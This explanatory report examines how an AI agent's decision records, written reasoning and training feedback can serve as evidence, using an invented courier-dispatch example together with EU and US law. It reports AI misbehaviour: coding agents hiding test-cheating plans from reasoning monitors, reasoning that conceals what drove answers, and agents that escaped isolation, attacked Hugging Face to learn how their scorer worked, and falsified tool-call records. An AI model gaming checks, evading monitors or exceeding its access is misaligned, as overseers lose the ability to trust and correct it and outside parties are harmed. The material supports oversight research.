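A planted hint is also artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions, such as an illogical step that the model treats as sound. When the researchers asked models to check their own reasoning in a separate session, Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged all 13 questions with confirmed errors, but it also flagged 40 of the other 56. The researchers took the 13 catches and similar results as a sign that the strongest models are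 aware of such errors, but a model that flags questions this often would have caught many of the 13 by chance.

### Editing the text and examining the network

Researchers can also alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes early experiments that cut short or paraphrased Claude models' reasoning, or inserted mistakes into it. If the answer stays the same after a cut, the model did not need the missing steps. If it stays the same after an inserted mistake, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the text or may have noticed the error and corrected it. The investigator has to read what the model wrote next to tell which happened.

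"Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity" calls a reasoning step *necessary* if the answer changes without it, and *sufficient* if the model reaches the same answer from that step alone. The sentence about distance could be sufficient for an offer to A without being necessary, since the model could read the distances in the observation. Testing for these properties requires only ordinary access to a model, so outsiders can test commercial systems. The researchers tested 16 leading models, including GPT-5.4. They also cite a study in which damaging a step no longer affected the answer once the model was 70 to 85 per cent of the way through its reasoning. An investigator who edited only the last few sentences could therefore wrongly conclude that the whole text was irrelevant to the answer.

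Researchers can also look for the influence inside the network with a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the network's internal values. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes to predict whether a model would use a planted hint. Before the model started writing its reasoning, the probes did as well as a language model that read the entire text. After the reasoning was complete, they did better. The network therefore held information about the hint's influence that its text did not fully reveal.

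In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) describe in words what happens in each layer of the network as it produces each piece of text, then train a classifier to detect unfaithful reasoning from these descriptions. The descriptions are interpretations, so they need the same testing as other post-hoc explanations.

### When training rewards the reasoning

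Suppose reviewers rate the dispatcher's written reasons, and the platform adds 0.1 to the reward for a reason they like. The dispatcher has passed over B because B refused offers while ill. If it writes this, the reviewers object and it gets no bonus, but it gets 0.1 if it writes that A was closer. The offer is the same either way, so the bonus makes the dispatcher more likely to cite distance without changing how it treats B.

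OpenAI found a similar effect in 2025. A monitor that read a coding agent's reasoning was very good at catching attempts to subvert the tests the agent's code had to pass. When researchers penalised the agent for revealing such plans in its reasoning, it learned to leave them out and often kept cheating.

Other training choices may also affect the stated reasoning. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute compared two runs in which models learned to cheat on coding tasks despite instructions not to. The model trained with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model (a *KL penalty*) cheated with unfaithful reasoning, while the model trained without it reasoned faithfully. The penalty may have kept the reasoning text close to that of the starting model, which did not usually state that it would cheat, while the reward changed the model's actions. This explanation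 is speculative, and one pair of runs cannot confirm it.

#### Keeping graders away from the text

A developer can reduce the pressure by hiding the reasoning from the graders, which are the programs and models that compute rewards. In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to its *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025) confirming that it had continued not to train on the chain of thought.

The company did not manage this with later models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* recounts that a technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward function in about 8 per cent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01 per cent of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic disclosed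 both errors itself.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests that reading the exact input to the grader in 100 random episodes could have caught the larger error. That error affected 8 per cent of episodes, so the chance of missing it would have been about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of finding the smaller error. Redwood also proposes altering only the reasoning in many episodes and checking whether the reward changes. Both checks require that the feedback record include everything the grader received, or that the developer be able to reconstruct it.

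OpenAI made a similar mistake when it accidentally graded chains of thought during reinforcement learning. It found the mistake with a system that scans past training runs. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that the affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of the episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. A general measure of how easily a monitor could read the model's reasoning stayed fairly constant. Redwood judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 per cent of its concern.

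The remaining concern is about rare statements, such as a mention of a dangerous goal, which may be the most valuable part of a log for an auditor. Suppose the model had mentioned such a goal in 0.1 per cent of the affected episodes and received a lower reward only in those. That would be 15 episodes in a million (Redwood's own figure is ten times higher because of an arithmetic error). The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal without visibly changing the general measure. Redwood put the chance of a harmful effect of this kind at perhaps 3 per cent.

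On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend withholding a model's reasoning from automated graders and keeping agent transcripts in write-once storage to prevent later edits. They do not cover how companies use a model after training.

Hiding the reasoning from graders may not be enough to prevent distortion. Redwood Research points out that rewarding final answers can also change how a model reasons, and that a new model trained on an older model's output may inherit flawed reasoning. An operator who says that no grader read the dispatcher's reasons has ruled out only one source of distortion.

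### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* defined *monitorability* as a monitor's ability to predict relevant properties of an agent's behaviour. This is a lower standard than faithfulness, because a monitor may need only one revealing sentence to detect cheating, whereas courier B wants to know everything that affected the offer.

OpenAI found that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at the scales then in use did not seem to make reasoning much harder to monitor. In March 2026, it published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, which treated the models' lack of control as reassuring for safety.

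OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a substantial decrease in monitorability. The company's tests include planted hints, problems with only a few valid solutions, and tasks where researchers can reliably check whether the model misbehaved. In each test, a monitor answers a question about what Astra did. Its score is the share of positive cases it catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it correctly clears. Shares of 0.8 and 0.9 give a score of 0.72, while a monitor that flags everything scores 0.

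Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most lengths of reasoning. Much of the gap arose because Astra wrote less and more often left its reasoning empty or nearly empty. In most cases, the gap narrowed when OpenAI compared longer texts of equal length.

It remained in two tests, one of them on health questions that include a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers overall, but in its reasoning Astra gave what looked like an independent medical justification. If the shift manager's note raises offers to A from 60 to 75 in 100 runs (invented figures), the note accounts for about 15 offers, but nobody can identify which ones. Each comes with a sensible explanation based on distance.

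Astra's final answers to these health questions acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's. In the study of 12 downloadable models, by contrast, the hint usually appeared in the reasoning. An operator should therefore store both the reasoning and the final answer.

OpenAI also measured how well models follow instructions about the style of their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. Success is a warning sign, because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to hide things. For texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens (pieces of words), GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded 1.7 per cent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 per cent and Astra 60.9 per cent. Astra could also complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning.

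OpenAI is still investigating what caused the increase in control. It is fairly confident that graders did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning, and quite confident that changes in the network's design do not explain the increase. Both control and the ability to work without written reasoning rose during reinforcement learning. The design, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly, has raised a separate worry. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) reports that several safety experts feared other companies would extend this approach until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning.

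Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 ranks the model among the most capable the company has tested at controlling its reasoning, and calls this "weak evidence" that the model may be harder to monitor.

OpenAI released Astra because the model respected safety restrictions more often than Sol in the company's alignment tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) still concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's reasoning. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that OpenAI evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. An operator who buys a model could ask for these results. The December research also suggests choosing a smaller model that reasons for longer. Such a model can match a larger one's performance and be easier to monitor, though it costs more to run.

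### The value of reasoning text as evidence

The case for storing the reasoning is strongest for hard tasks. If a model cannot solve a problem without writing out the steps, some of the reasoning it relies on has to appear in the text. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal reasoning it needed inside unrelated text. In OpenAI's tests, monitors with access to the reasoning also did much better than those given only actions and final answers.

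However, choosing between two couriers is easy, and a capable model could do it from the observation alone, so the argument offers little support for the sentence written at 18:42. It would apply better to a plan for the whole evening, with dozens of couriers and orders. The argument will apply to fewer tasks as models do more without written reasoning.

Reasoning text can also help an investigator decide where to look. In the 2025 coding experiments, OpenAI noticed two forms of cheating that worked in nearly all the agent's training environments. Both appeared as sharp rises in the monitor's detections. The actions alone might eventually have revealed the cheating, but the reasoning made the agent's intention much clearer.

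An admission in the text is usually better evidence than silence. Suppose the manager's note influences 20 per cent of the dispatcher's decisions. The dispatcher mentions the note in 40 per cent of the decisions it influences and in 2 per cent of the others (invented figures). If the reasoning mentions the note, the probability that the note influenced the decision rises from 20 to 83 per cent:

$$\frac{0.2\times 0.4}{0.2\times 0.4+0.8\times 0.02}=0.83$$

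If the reasoning does not mention the note, the probability falls only to 13 per cent, so an investigator who found no mention of it in the entry for 18:42 would have learned very little.

An agent's written reasoning is not necessarily a reliable account of why it acted. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of Anthropic's safety tests, points out that a monitor misses any reasoning that never reaches the text. It adds that most of the evaluating models come from the same family as the model being tested, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The wording can also mislead. In some coding tests, Astra described a way around the rules as ordinary reorganisation of the code, while Sol more openly called it a bypass.

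Several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. Both sides of the dispute could accept a rule that the reasoning text may suggest a finding but cannot establish one alone. An investigator can compare the text with logged actions, as with the complaints agent's search, or rerun the decision with one fact changed.

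To make such checks possible, an operator has to store more than the sentence itself:

| Stored with the rationale | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| Which model wrote it, and whether before or after the action | To know whether it could have influenced the decision |
| Whether it is the full text or a summary | To judge what an omission means |
| The final answer and all tool calls | To find admissions and contradictions elsewhere |
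| The full input, model version and settings | To repeat the decision with a fact or sentence changed |
| What graders could read during training | To judge whether rewards shaped the wording |

The last item comes from the model's developer, which is often a different company from the platform. If the developer does not disclose it, neither the platform nor courier B can find out whether training rewarded the dispatcher for giving reasons that people like.

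## What regulators and outside investigators can learn from the logs

Courier B can only ask the platform for its records, but a regulator may be able to demand them. What the regulator learns depends on what the platform was required to record. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has rules on logs, access to them, and systems that keep learning.

### The logging duty in the AI Act

The duty applies to *high-risk* systems. These include AI in products covered by Annex I of the Act, such as machinery, and AI for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring. Annex III also includes systems that allocate work based on people's behaviour or personal traits. A dispatcher that considers refused offers would probably qualify, while one that considers only distance and waiting time might not. This example assumes that the invented dispatcher qualifies.

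Under the official text, in the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically "over the lifetime of the system". The logs have to cover events that are relevant to three purposes:

1. identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification;
2. helping the *provider*, the company that develops the system, to monitor it after release;
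3. helping the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, to monitor its operation.

A platform that builds its own dispatcher is both provider and deployer. "Risk" here means a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. These logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. For all other high-risk systems, the provider decides which events are relevant. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026), a single-author preprint that includes a close reading of the Act, points out that even credit-scoring systems have no minimum log contents.

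The duty does not apply yet. In July 2026, the EU postponed it from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. For products under Annex I, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives a date of 2 August 2028. According to the amending regulation, the EU postponed the duty because standards and national authorities were not ready.

### What authorities can obtain

The Act treats logs differently from other evidence about a system:

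| Material | Minimum time the company must keep it | Authorities' access |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic logs | Six months | On a reasoned request to the provider |
| Technical documentation | Ten years | Yes |
| Training, validation and test data | None stated in the rules on logs and documentation | Yes |
| Source code | None stated in the rules on logs and documentation | On a reasoned request, after other evidence has proved insufficient |

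Both providers and deployers have to keep logs, but only those under their control. If an agent uses several outside services, there may be no company with the complete record. Mahale also notes that the description of a system must be kept twenty times as long as the record of what it did. If the rainy weeks were in October and courier B complained the following May, the platform could lawfully have deleted the October logs.

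Another article obliges a provider to investigate a serious incident, such as a death. It has applied since 2 August 2026, and for the first sixteen months providers of Annex III systems may have to investigate incidents even though they were not required to keep logs. During its investigation, the provider must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. This restriction covers only changes made as part of the investigation, so a routine training update could still replace the policy that caused the incident. The provider would need to save a copy of that policy.

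### Systems that keep learning

Article 15 of the Act requires the provider of a system that continues to learn after release to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. The dispatcher could create such a loop if it stopped offering couriers long approaches and so collected no new evidence about them.

A *substantial modification* is a change after release that the provider did not plan in its initial conformity assessment, the process of showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose. It requires a new assessment, but Article 43 exempts changes to a learning system if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

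Suppose the platform's documentation says that after each weekly training update, 15 to 25 per cent of offers will go to couriers more than eight minutes away (the figures are invented). An update that moves the share from 20 to 17 per cent is a planned change. An update that cuts it to 5 per cent could be a substantial modification if the platform's safeguards against biased feedback have also stopped working.

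### Whether the feedback must be in the log

These rules suggest an argument for a legal duty to log feedback:

1. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications.
2. A learning update can be such an event.
3. The logs must therefore contain the feedback behind the update.

The first premise follows the wording of Article 12 closely, although the provider has considerable freedom to judge what is relevant.

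A planned update is not a substantial modification, but it can still create a risk. If training within the documented limits taught the dispatcher to penalise couriers who had been ill, the update would be relevant to the first purpose of the logs even though the platform had planned it.

The conclusion does not follow from these premises, because a regulator can identify a problem without knowing its cause. To find that policy 32 makes too few offers to distant couriers, the regulator needs the policy version, the date of the update and the share of offers before and after. The rewards would help explain the change, but Article 12 refers only to identifying such situations. The conclusion would follow only if nobody could identify the problem without the feedback.

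Rewards sometimes shift before the policy does. For example, if the platform replaces the courier's tap on "delivered" with a location signal, speed scores may shift weeks before the policy changes noticeably. The change of source would then be an early warning and worth logging. But it might be enough to log the new source and a daily summary of the scores, without the reward for every delivery.

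The duty could be read more broadly, because the logs are meant to provide "traceability" and the Act does not define that term. Courts have not interpreted the duty because it does not apply yet. On the present wording, there is a strong case for logging updates, a reasonable case for logging important changes in feedback, and a weak case for keeping a full feedback record of every decision.

Whether the logs include rewards may also depend on how the system learns. If the dispatcher learns while in service, its rewards arrive during operation, and the platform could reasonably log them as events. If the platform trains each policy in a separate run, the rewards are training data. A regulator who wants the speed scores from the rainy weeks should then request the training data instead of the operating logs. The technical documentation, which is kept for ten years, would describe that data,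 but a description is not enough to replay an update.

### The unfinished standards

Two technical standards are meant to add detail to the logging duty. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging in AI systems, and prEN 18229-1 is a European draft written for the AI Act. Once the EU publishes a reference to a European standard in its *Official Journal*, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Mahale found no such reference for any standard under the Act.

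*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that neither text was final in June 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final draft stage, and prEN 18229-1 was open for public comment until 20 August. A directory entry, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, still listed ISO/IEC 24970 as a final draft in September. The catalogue page for an earlier draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), gives 14 June 2027 as the publication date of the European version. Companies would then have less than six months before the first deadline.

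Under the 2025 draft, the operator chooses which events to log according to risk and must explain and justify its criteria in the technical documentation, so a regulator could ask why the platform left out a field. The draft lists model drift as an event that triggers logging and has a subclause on logging model development for audits. According to its introduction, developers often can't tell what to log until a system is running, which is too late for the decisions it has already made.

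VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association, lists the information that the international draft requires: error codes, severity levels, recovery steps, timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy allows, user identifiers. This information would help an engineer diagnose a crash. Courier B's case involves no error of this kind, so the regulator would need the permitted actions, the propensity and the reward version.

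The European draft could be more demanding, but the European Commission's request for it doesn't name any log content. The Commission asked for specifications that cover all the elements of Article 12. Mahale describes this as circular, because the article leaves the details to the standard and the request refers back to the article.

### Recording what the human overseer did

The Act also requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. *Agentic process evidence* (2026), a preprint on records of AI agents' work, stresses that this duty is separate from the duty to keep a log.

 

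A log may show that a supervisor approved an offer but not whether the supervisor had the information or time to judge it. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) therefore argues that a bare log can satisfy part of the recording duty and still fail as evidence of oversight.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from a workshop at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, proposes a minimum set of records for work that people and AI systems share:

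| Record | Example from the courier platform |
|---|---|
| Transfers of authority | A supervisor takes over dispatch at 18:30 |
| Declared and observed role of the system | The company calls it advisory, but it sends offers itself |
| Oversight checkpoints | The supervisor sees A's and B's waiting times before approving |
| Repair episodes | The supervisor notices an error and withdraws an offer |
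| Grounding signals | The facts that support the recommendation |
| Owner of the final decision | The supervisor, not the dispatcher |

The paper applies this schema to an invented hiring process and to *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian case in which the airline had to compensate a customer its chatbot had misinformed about fares. These examples illustrate the schema but do not test whether it improves oversight.

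The paper also claims that ordinary system logs are not enough to comply with Article 12 when people and AI systems work together on high-risk tasks. Article 12 gives this claim only limited support, because it requires the names of human verifiers only for remote biometric identification. The separate oversight duty is a stronger basis for the claim.

*Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a team at one company that spent about 32 person-hours installing a logging tool for its language-model software. The team could then trace the model's calls and diagnose errors, but the log identified only the customer organisation, not the individual who had checked a result. Identifying that person would have meant changing the login system and could have conflicted with privacy.

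### Finding the step that caused a decision

A regulator may want to know which step in an agent's work caused a decision. Mahale uses a small artificial example to show what the log would need to contain. An agent takes four steps, each with a result of 0 or 1. Step 2 looks something up, and step 4 copies that result nine times in ten and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of the results of steps 2 and 4, while steps 1 and 3 have no effect. In the logged run, steps 2 and 4 both gave 1, so the outcome was 1.

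An investigator can test whether a step mattered by redrawing its result at random. In a run where step 1 is irrelevant and step 2 decides the outcome, if the investigator also redraws all later steps, testing either step lowers the average outcome to 0.5, because both tests redraw step 2. If the later steps instead reuse the random numbers from the original run, redrawing step 1 has no effect, while redrawing step 2 still lowers the average to 0.5.

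The second test separates the two steps, but it requires the original random numbers. It can also miss a real cause, because in about one run in ten, step 4 reverses the lookup and the outcome is 0.5 regardless of step 2's result.

Even with a complete log, a regulator that orders a company to identify the cause of an outcome has to specify how to determine it. Mahale compared two rules for doing this in 60 runs. One picks the last step that still had a detectable effect on the outcome, which was always step 4. The other picks the step whose own result made the largest difference, which was step 2 in 52 runs. Both answers are defensible. Mahale has not tried these methods on a real system, and Article 12 does not expressly require a company to store the random numbers.

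### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US credit law regulates lenders' explanations more directly than their logs. Under Regulation B, a lender's stated reasons for refusing an application must be specific and must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

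In 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, said that lenders using AI could choose reasons from a sample list only if those reasons were accurate. It withdrew this guidance in May 2025. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) points out that the requirement is in Regulation B and that the 2026 amendments left the requirement unchanged.

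One paper describes language-model agents that check the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. About four in five cases finished on the same day, whereas cases had typically taken two to three days before. The agents' tool calls were logged from the start, but an internal audit found that nobody could match them to the applicants' cases. In another failure, the agents consulted an outdated policy and required extra checks from customers who no longer needed them.

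The team then attached a case number to every tool call. Before the system issues a decision, their reference design also checks the record for gaps in the numbering and confirms that it contains the policy version, the tool calls and the decision. If anything is missing, the case goes to a person. Guda and colleagues prove that this check detects violations of their rules, but only if every action passes through the recording system under the right case number. An internal review found the resulting records adequate, but the paper reports no outside test.

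Even with a complete record, the lender can give inaccurate reasons if it doesn't test which factors mattered. It may also find several true reasons, but it must give the principal ones, so it can't choose freely among them.

Regulation B, the credit rule, helps investigators by giving them a claim to check. If a lender cites high debt, an investigator can compare that reason with the logged inputs and query the model. Under Article 12 of the AI Act, the platform can have a valid log that doesn't state why it passed over courier B. The Act separately gives some affected people a right to an explanation, but Regulation B would not help a courier because it covers only credit.

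### The Hugging Face investigation

A 2026 investigation shows what outsiders can learn from unusually full records. In July of that year, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their isolation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

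Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI by agreement with the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

#### The records

The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board. They also had about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and full written reasoning. They questioned nine OpenAI researchers, but could not run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated, or retrieve data from OpenAI's systems themselves.

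OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI provided a broader set covering agents that had used the message board. To check how complete this set was, METR took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the actions that sent them. It estimated that the transcripts covered slightly more than 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. A regulator could use the same method wherever two records describe the same events.

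The transcripts had no times for individual actions. METR had to reconstruct them and checked its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 joined the attack. Of 533 already active there, more than 90 per cent joined quickly. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but METR studied only those that used the board, so its figures do not show how many of the others would have joined if they had found it.

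#### What METR inferred about motives

METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to understand the program that scored the agents' tasks. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. They had already worked out how to produce the expected answers, but believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. They hoped Hugging Face's data would reveal how the scorer worked.

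That belief was wrong, because OpenAI's scorer made no such check. An investigator with only the agents' actions and the scorer's code would have struggled to explain why the agents did not submit the stolen answers. The belief appears in their written reasoning and fits their behaviour, since stolen answers would have been of little use if the scorer had made the check. The agents also recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. According to METR, they joined it because they thought it would help the group and because they tended to help their peers.

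METR calls its answers preliminary, partly because it could not read all the evidence. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them, using roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran the same model. The analysis contained errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent under investigation. One summary did not make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. METR noticed no deliberate lies but was not confident it would have detected them.

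At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 per cent, also contained false records of tool calls, in which the recorded command differed from the one that ran. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. The agents' reasoning suggested that the false entries were meant to deceive the scorer, not human readers. A hash chain would have preserved these entries, so an operator also needs a recorder that the agent cannot access.

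The terms of the investigation limited what outsiders could verify. OpenAI set the period under review, could remove non-public information from the published report, and limited METR to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. METR states that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR also admits that it considered whether its report might discourage companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some editorial judgements.

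#### What remained unknown

The investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they followed requests from the message board, but METR could not pursue this. METR also did not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

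METR wants investigators to have much broader access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that this would include running every model involved and searching the training data for similar incidents. METR also recommends removing parts of the training data to measure their influence. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI could retrain the research model without the episodes that rewarded collaboration, then run a similar test to see whether its agents still joined the attack.

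## What an affected person can find out

OpenAI agreed to let METR's investigators read transcripts and question staff. Courier B has no such agreement with the platform and has to rely on legal rights. In the European Union, these come mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the AI Act and the Platform Work Directive.

### Access and explanation under the GDPR

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to a copy of the personal data that a company processes about them. For B, this would include the logged distance and waiting time, and probably the propensity of 0.20, since the platform generated it about B. This right applies even if a supervisor made the final decision.

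The right to an explanation is narrower, covering only decisions that a company bases solely on automated processing and that have legal or similarly significant effects on the person. A single missed delivery worth a few euros might not qualify, but regular forty-minute gaps that reduce a courier's income are a stronger case.

The leading judgment is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

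The Court held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The company must provide one even if its system is complex. For a credit profile, a national court may accept a statement of how far the result would have changed with different personal data.

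If the dispatcher passed over courier B because B had refused offers, the words "actually applied" mean that the platform could not meet this standard by mentioning only that A was closer.

B will find it harder to prove that an explanation is false. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted CK to receive the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, which would have let her check the company's account. The Court of Justice did not make such a list compulsory, but it did require the company to explain why the actual assessment differed from the one it had sent her. After CK won a final judgment in October 2019, it took more than five years to establish what the company had to tell her.

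### The Uber and Ola rulings

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola had already tested these rights in Dutch cases about how work was allocated. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that several of the companies' processes were automated decisions with significant effects on drivers. These included assigning rides, setting fares and calculating the probability that a driver was committing fraud. Uber said that its staff were involved in deactivating the accounts of drivers suspected of fraud, but the court considered their involvement little more than symbolic.

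Both companies argued that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The court ruled that this did not justify withholding the information, and rejected the argument that drivers were abusing their rights by making requests as part of a union campaign. In October 2023, a lower court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply fully in the case of two drivers.

Assigning rides is very similar to assigning deliveries, so B could cite these rulings, but they do not bind courts in other countries.

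### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 entitles people to a clear and meaningful explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. As Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out, this right also covers decisions in which a human took part, unlike the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right, so it would help B most if a supervisor had approved the offer to A.

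It is unclear when B can start using Article 86. The AI Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, did not postpone Article 86. But the rules that would classify a dispatcher as high-risk do not start until 2 December 2027, the same date as the logging duty. A platform could argue that no dispatcher is legally high-risk until then, so Article 86 cannot yet apply to one.

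The amendment also limits the Act's effect on older systems. If a private company puts a high-risk system into service before the classification rules start, the Act applies only once the system's design changes significantly after that date. The amendment does not settle whether weekly training updates to a policy count as design changes. If they do not, a dispatcher already in use could stay outside Article 86 for years.

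### The Platform Work Directive

The Platform Work Directive of 2024 suits B's complaint best. It covers decisions that an automated system takes or supports, explicitly including those about access to work assignments. Platforms must disclose the main parameters of such a system and their relative importance. Workers can ask for an explanation of a decision and then for a review, and the platform must reply to the review request in writing within two weeks. According to the National Law Review, the directive's duties on automated systems go beyond those in the AI Act.

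However, a directive is addressed to governments, and a courier normally cannot enforce it against a private company until national law contains the same rights. Ius Laboris' *EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) gives the deadline for national laws as 2 December 2026, which is still eight weeks away in October 2026. Progress varies, and CMS's *From gig to guarantee*, a law firm's guide, reports that Hungary had not yet taken any steps. Governments may also go beyond the directive's minimum standards, as *A window of opportunity at risk*, a commentary on Germany's plans, notes. B's rights in December will therefore depend on the country.

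### "Why was I not offered that job?"

B sends the platform this question about order 7731. The decision record contains most of the answer, but some of its entries also concern other people or the platform's own technology:

| Logged field | What B can learn | What the platform may want to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | B was eligible for the job | A's identity |
| Observation | The system had B at nine minutes away and idle for 40 minutes | A's distance and waiting time |
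| Propensity | B had a 20 per cent chance of the offer | A's 70 per cent chance |
| Selection | A weighted random draw decided | Nothing |
| Policy version | Policy 31 made the choice | The network itself |
| Override | Nobody changed the choice | A supervisor's name, if one had intervened |

To say which facts mattered, the platform has to test policy 31 with changed figures for B, as described earlier. With the same invented results, a truthful short answer could read as follows:

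> At 18:42, our system could offer this job to you or to one other courier, or hold it. It used your distance from the restaurant (nine minutes) and the time since your last job (40 minutes). You had a 20 per cent chance of getting the offer. The system chose at random, weighted by the chance of each option, and picked the other courier. Your distance affected your chance more than the time since your last job did. If you had been four minutes away, your chance would have been about 45 per cent. No member of staff changed the choice.

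From this answer, B can learn which data were used and how a change in them would have affected the result. The Court of Justice suggested this kind of information for credit profiles. B could also correct the data, for example by showing that the restaurant was only five minutes away.

An answer about the 18:42 decision does not explain why the policy prefers short approaches, and it does not cover the rest of the evening. B was a candidate in twelve decisions during the forty minutes, including the one at 18:42. If B's chance was 20 per cent each time, the probability of getting no offers at all was 0.8 to the power of 12, or about 7 per cent. If it was 20 per cent at 18:42 but only 5 per cent in the other eleven decisions, the probability was 46 per cent. B was unlucky in the first case, but in the second the policy gave B a low chance in eleven of the twelve decisions. B could not learn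 which case applied from an answer about 18:42 alone.

#### When the choice was random

The log might instead show that the policy gave B the highest propensity, 0.70 against 0.20 for A, and that the random draw picked A anyway. In that case, no fact about B explains the result. If the platform replied that it picked A because A was closer, it would be giving a false reason, even though A was closer. The Court of Justice did not discuss random choices, but the draw was part of the procedure actually applied, so an honest answer has to mention it.

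B can check whether the draws were fair over a longer period using only personal records. The sum of B's propensities is the number of offers B should have received on average. Over 100 decisions with a propensity of 0.20 each, that would be 20 offers, with a standard deviation of 4. A courier who received 16 would have no reason for suspicion. If the draws were fair and independent, the chance of receiving six or fewer would be below 1 in 10,000. Such a result would suggest a faulty random-number generator, like the one in Microsoft's support bot, or supervisors who redirected offers without recording it.

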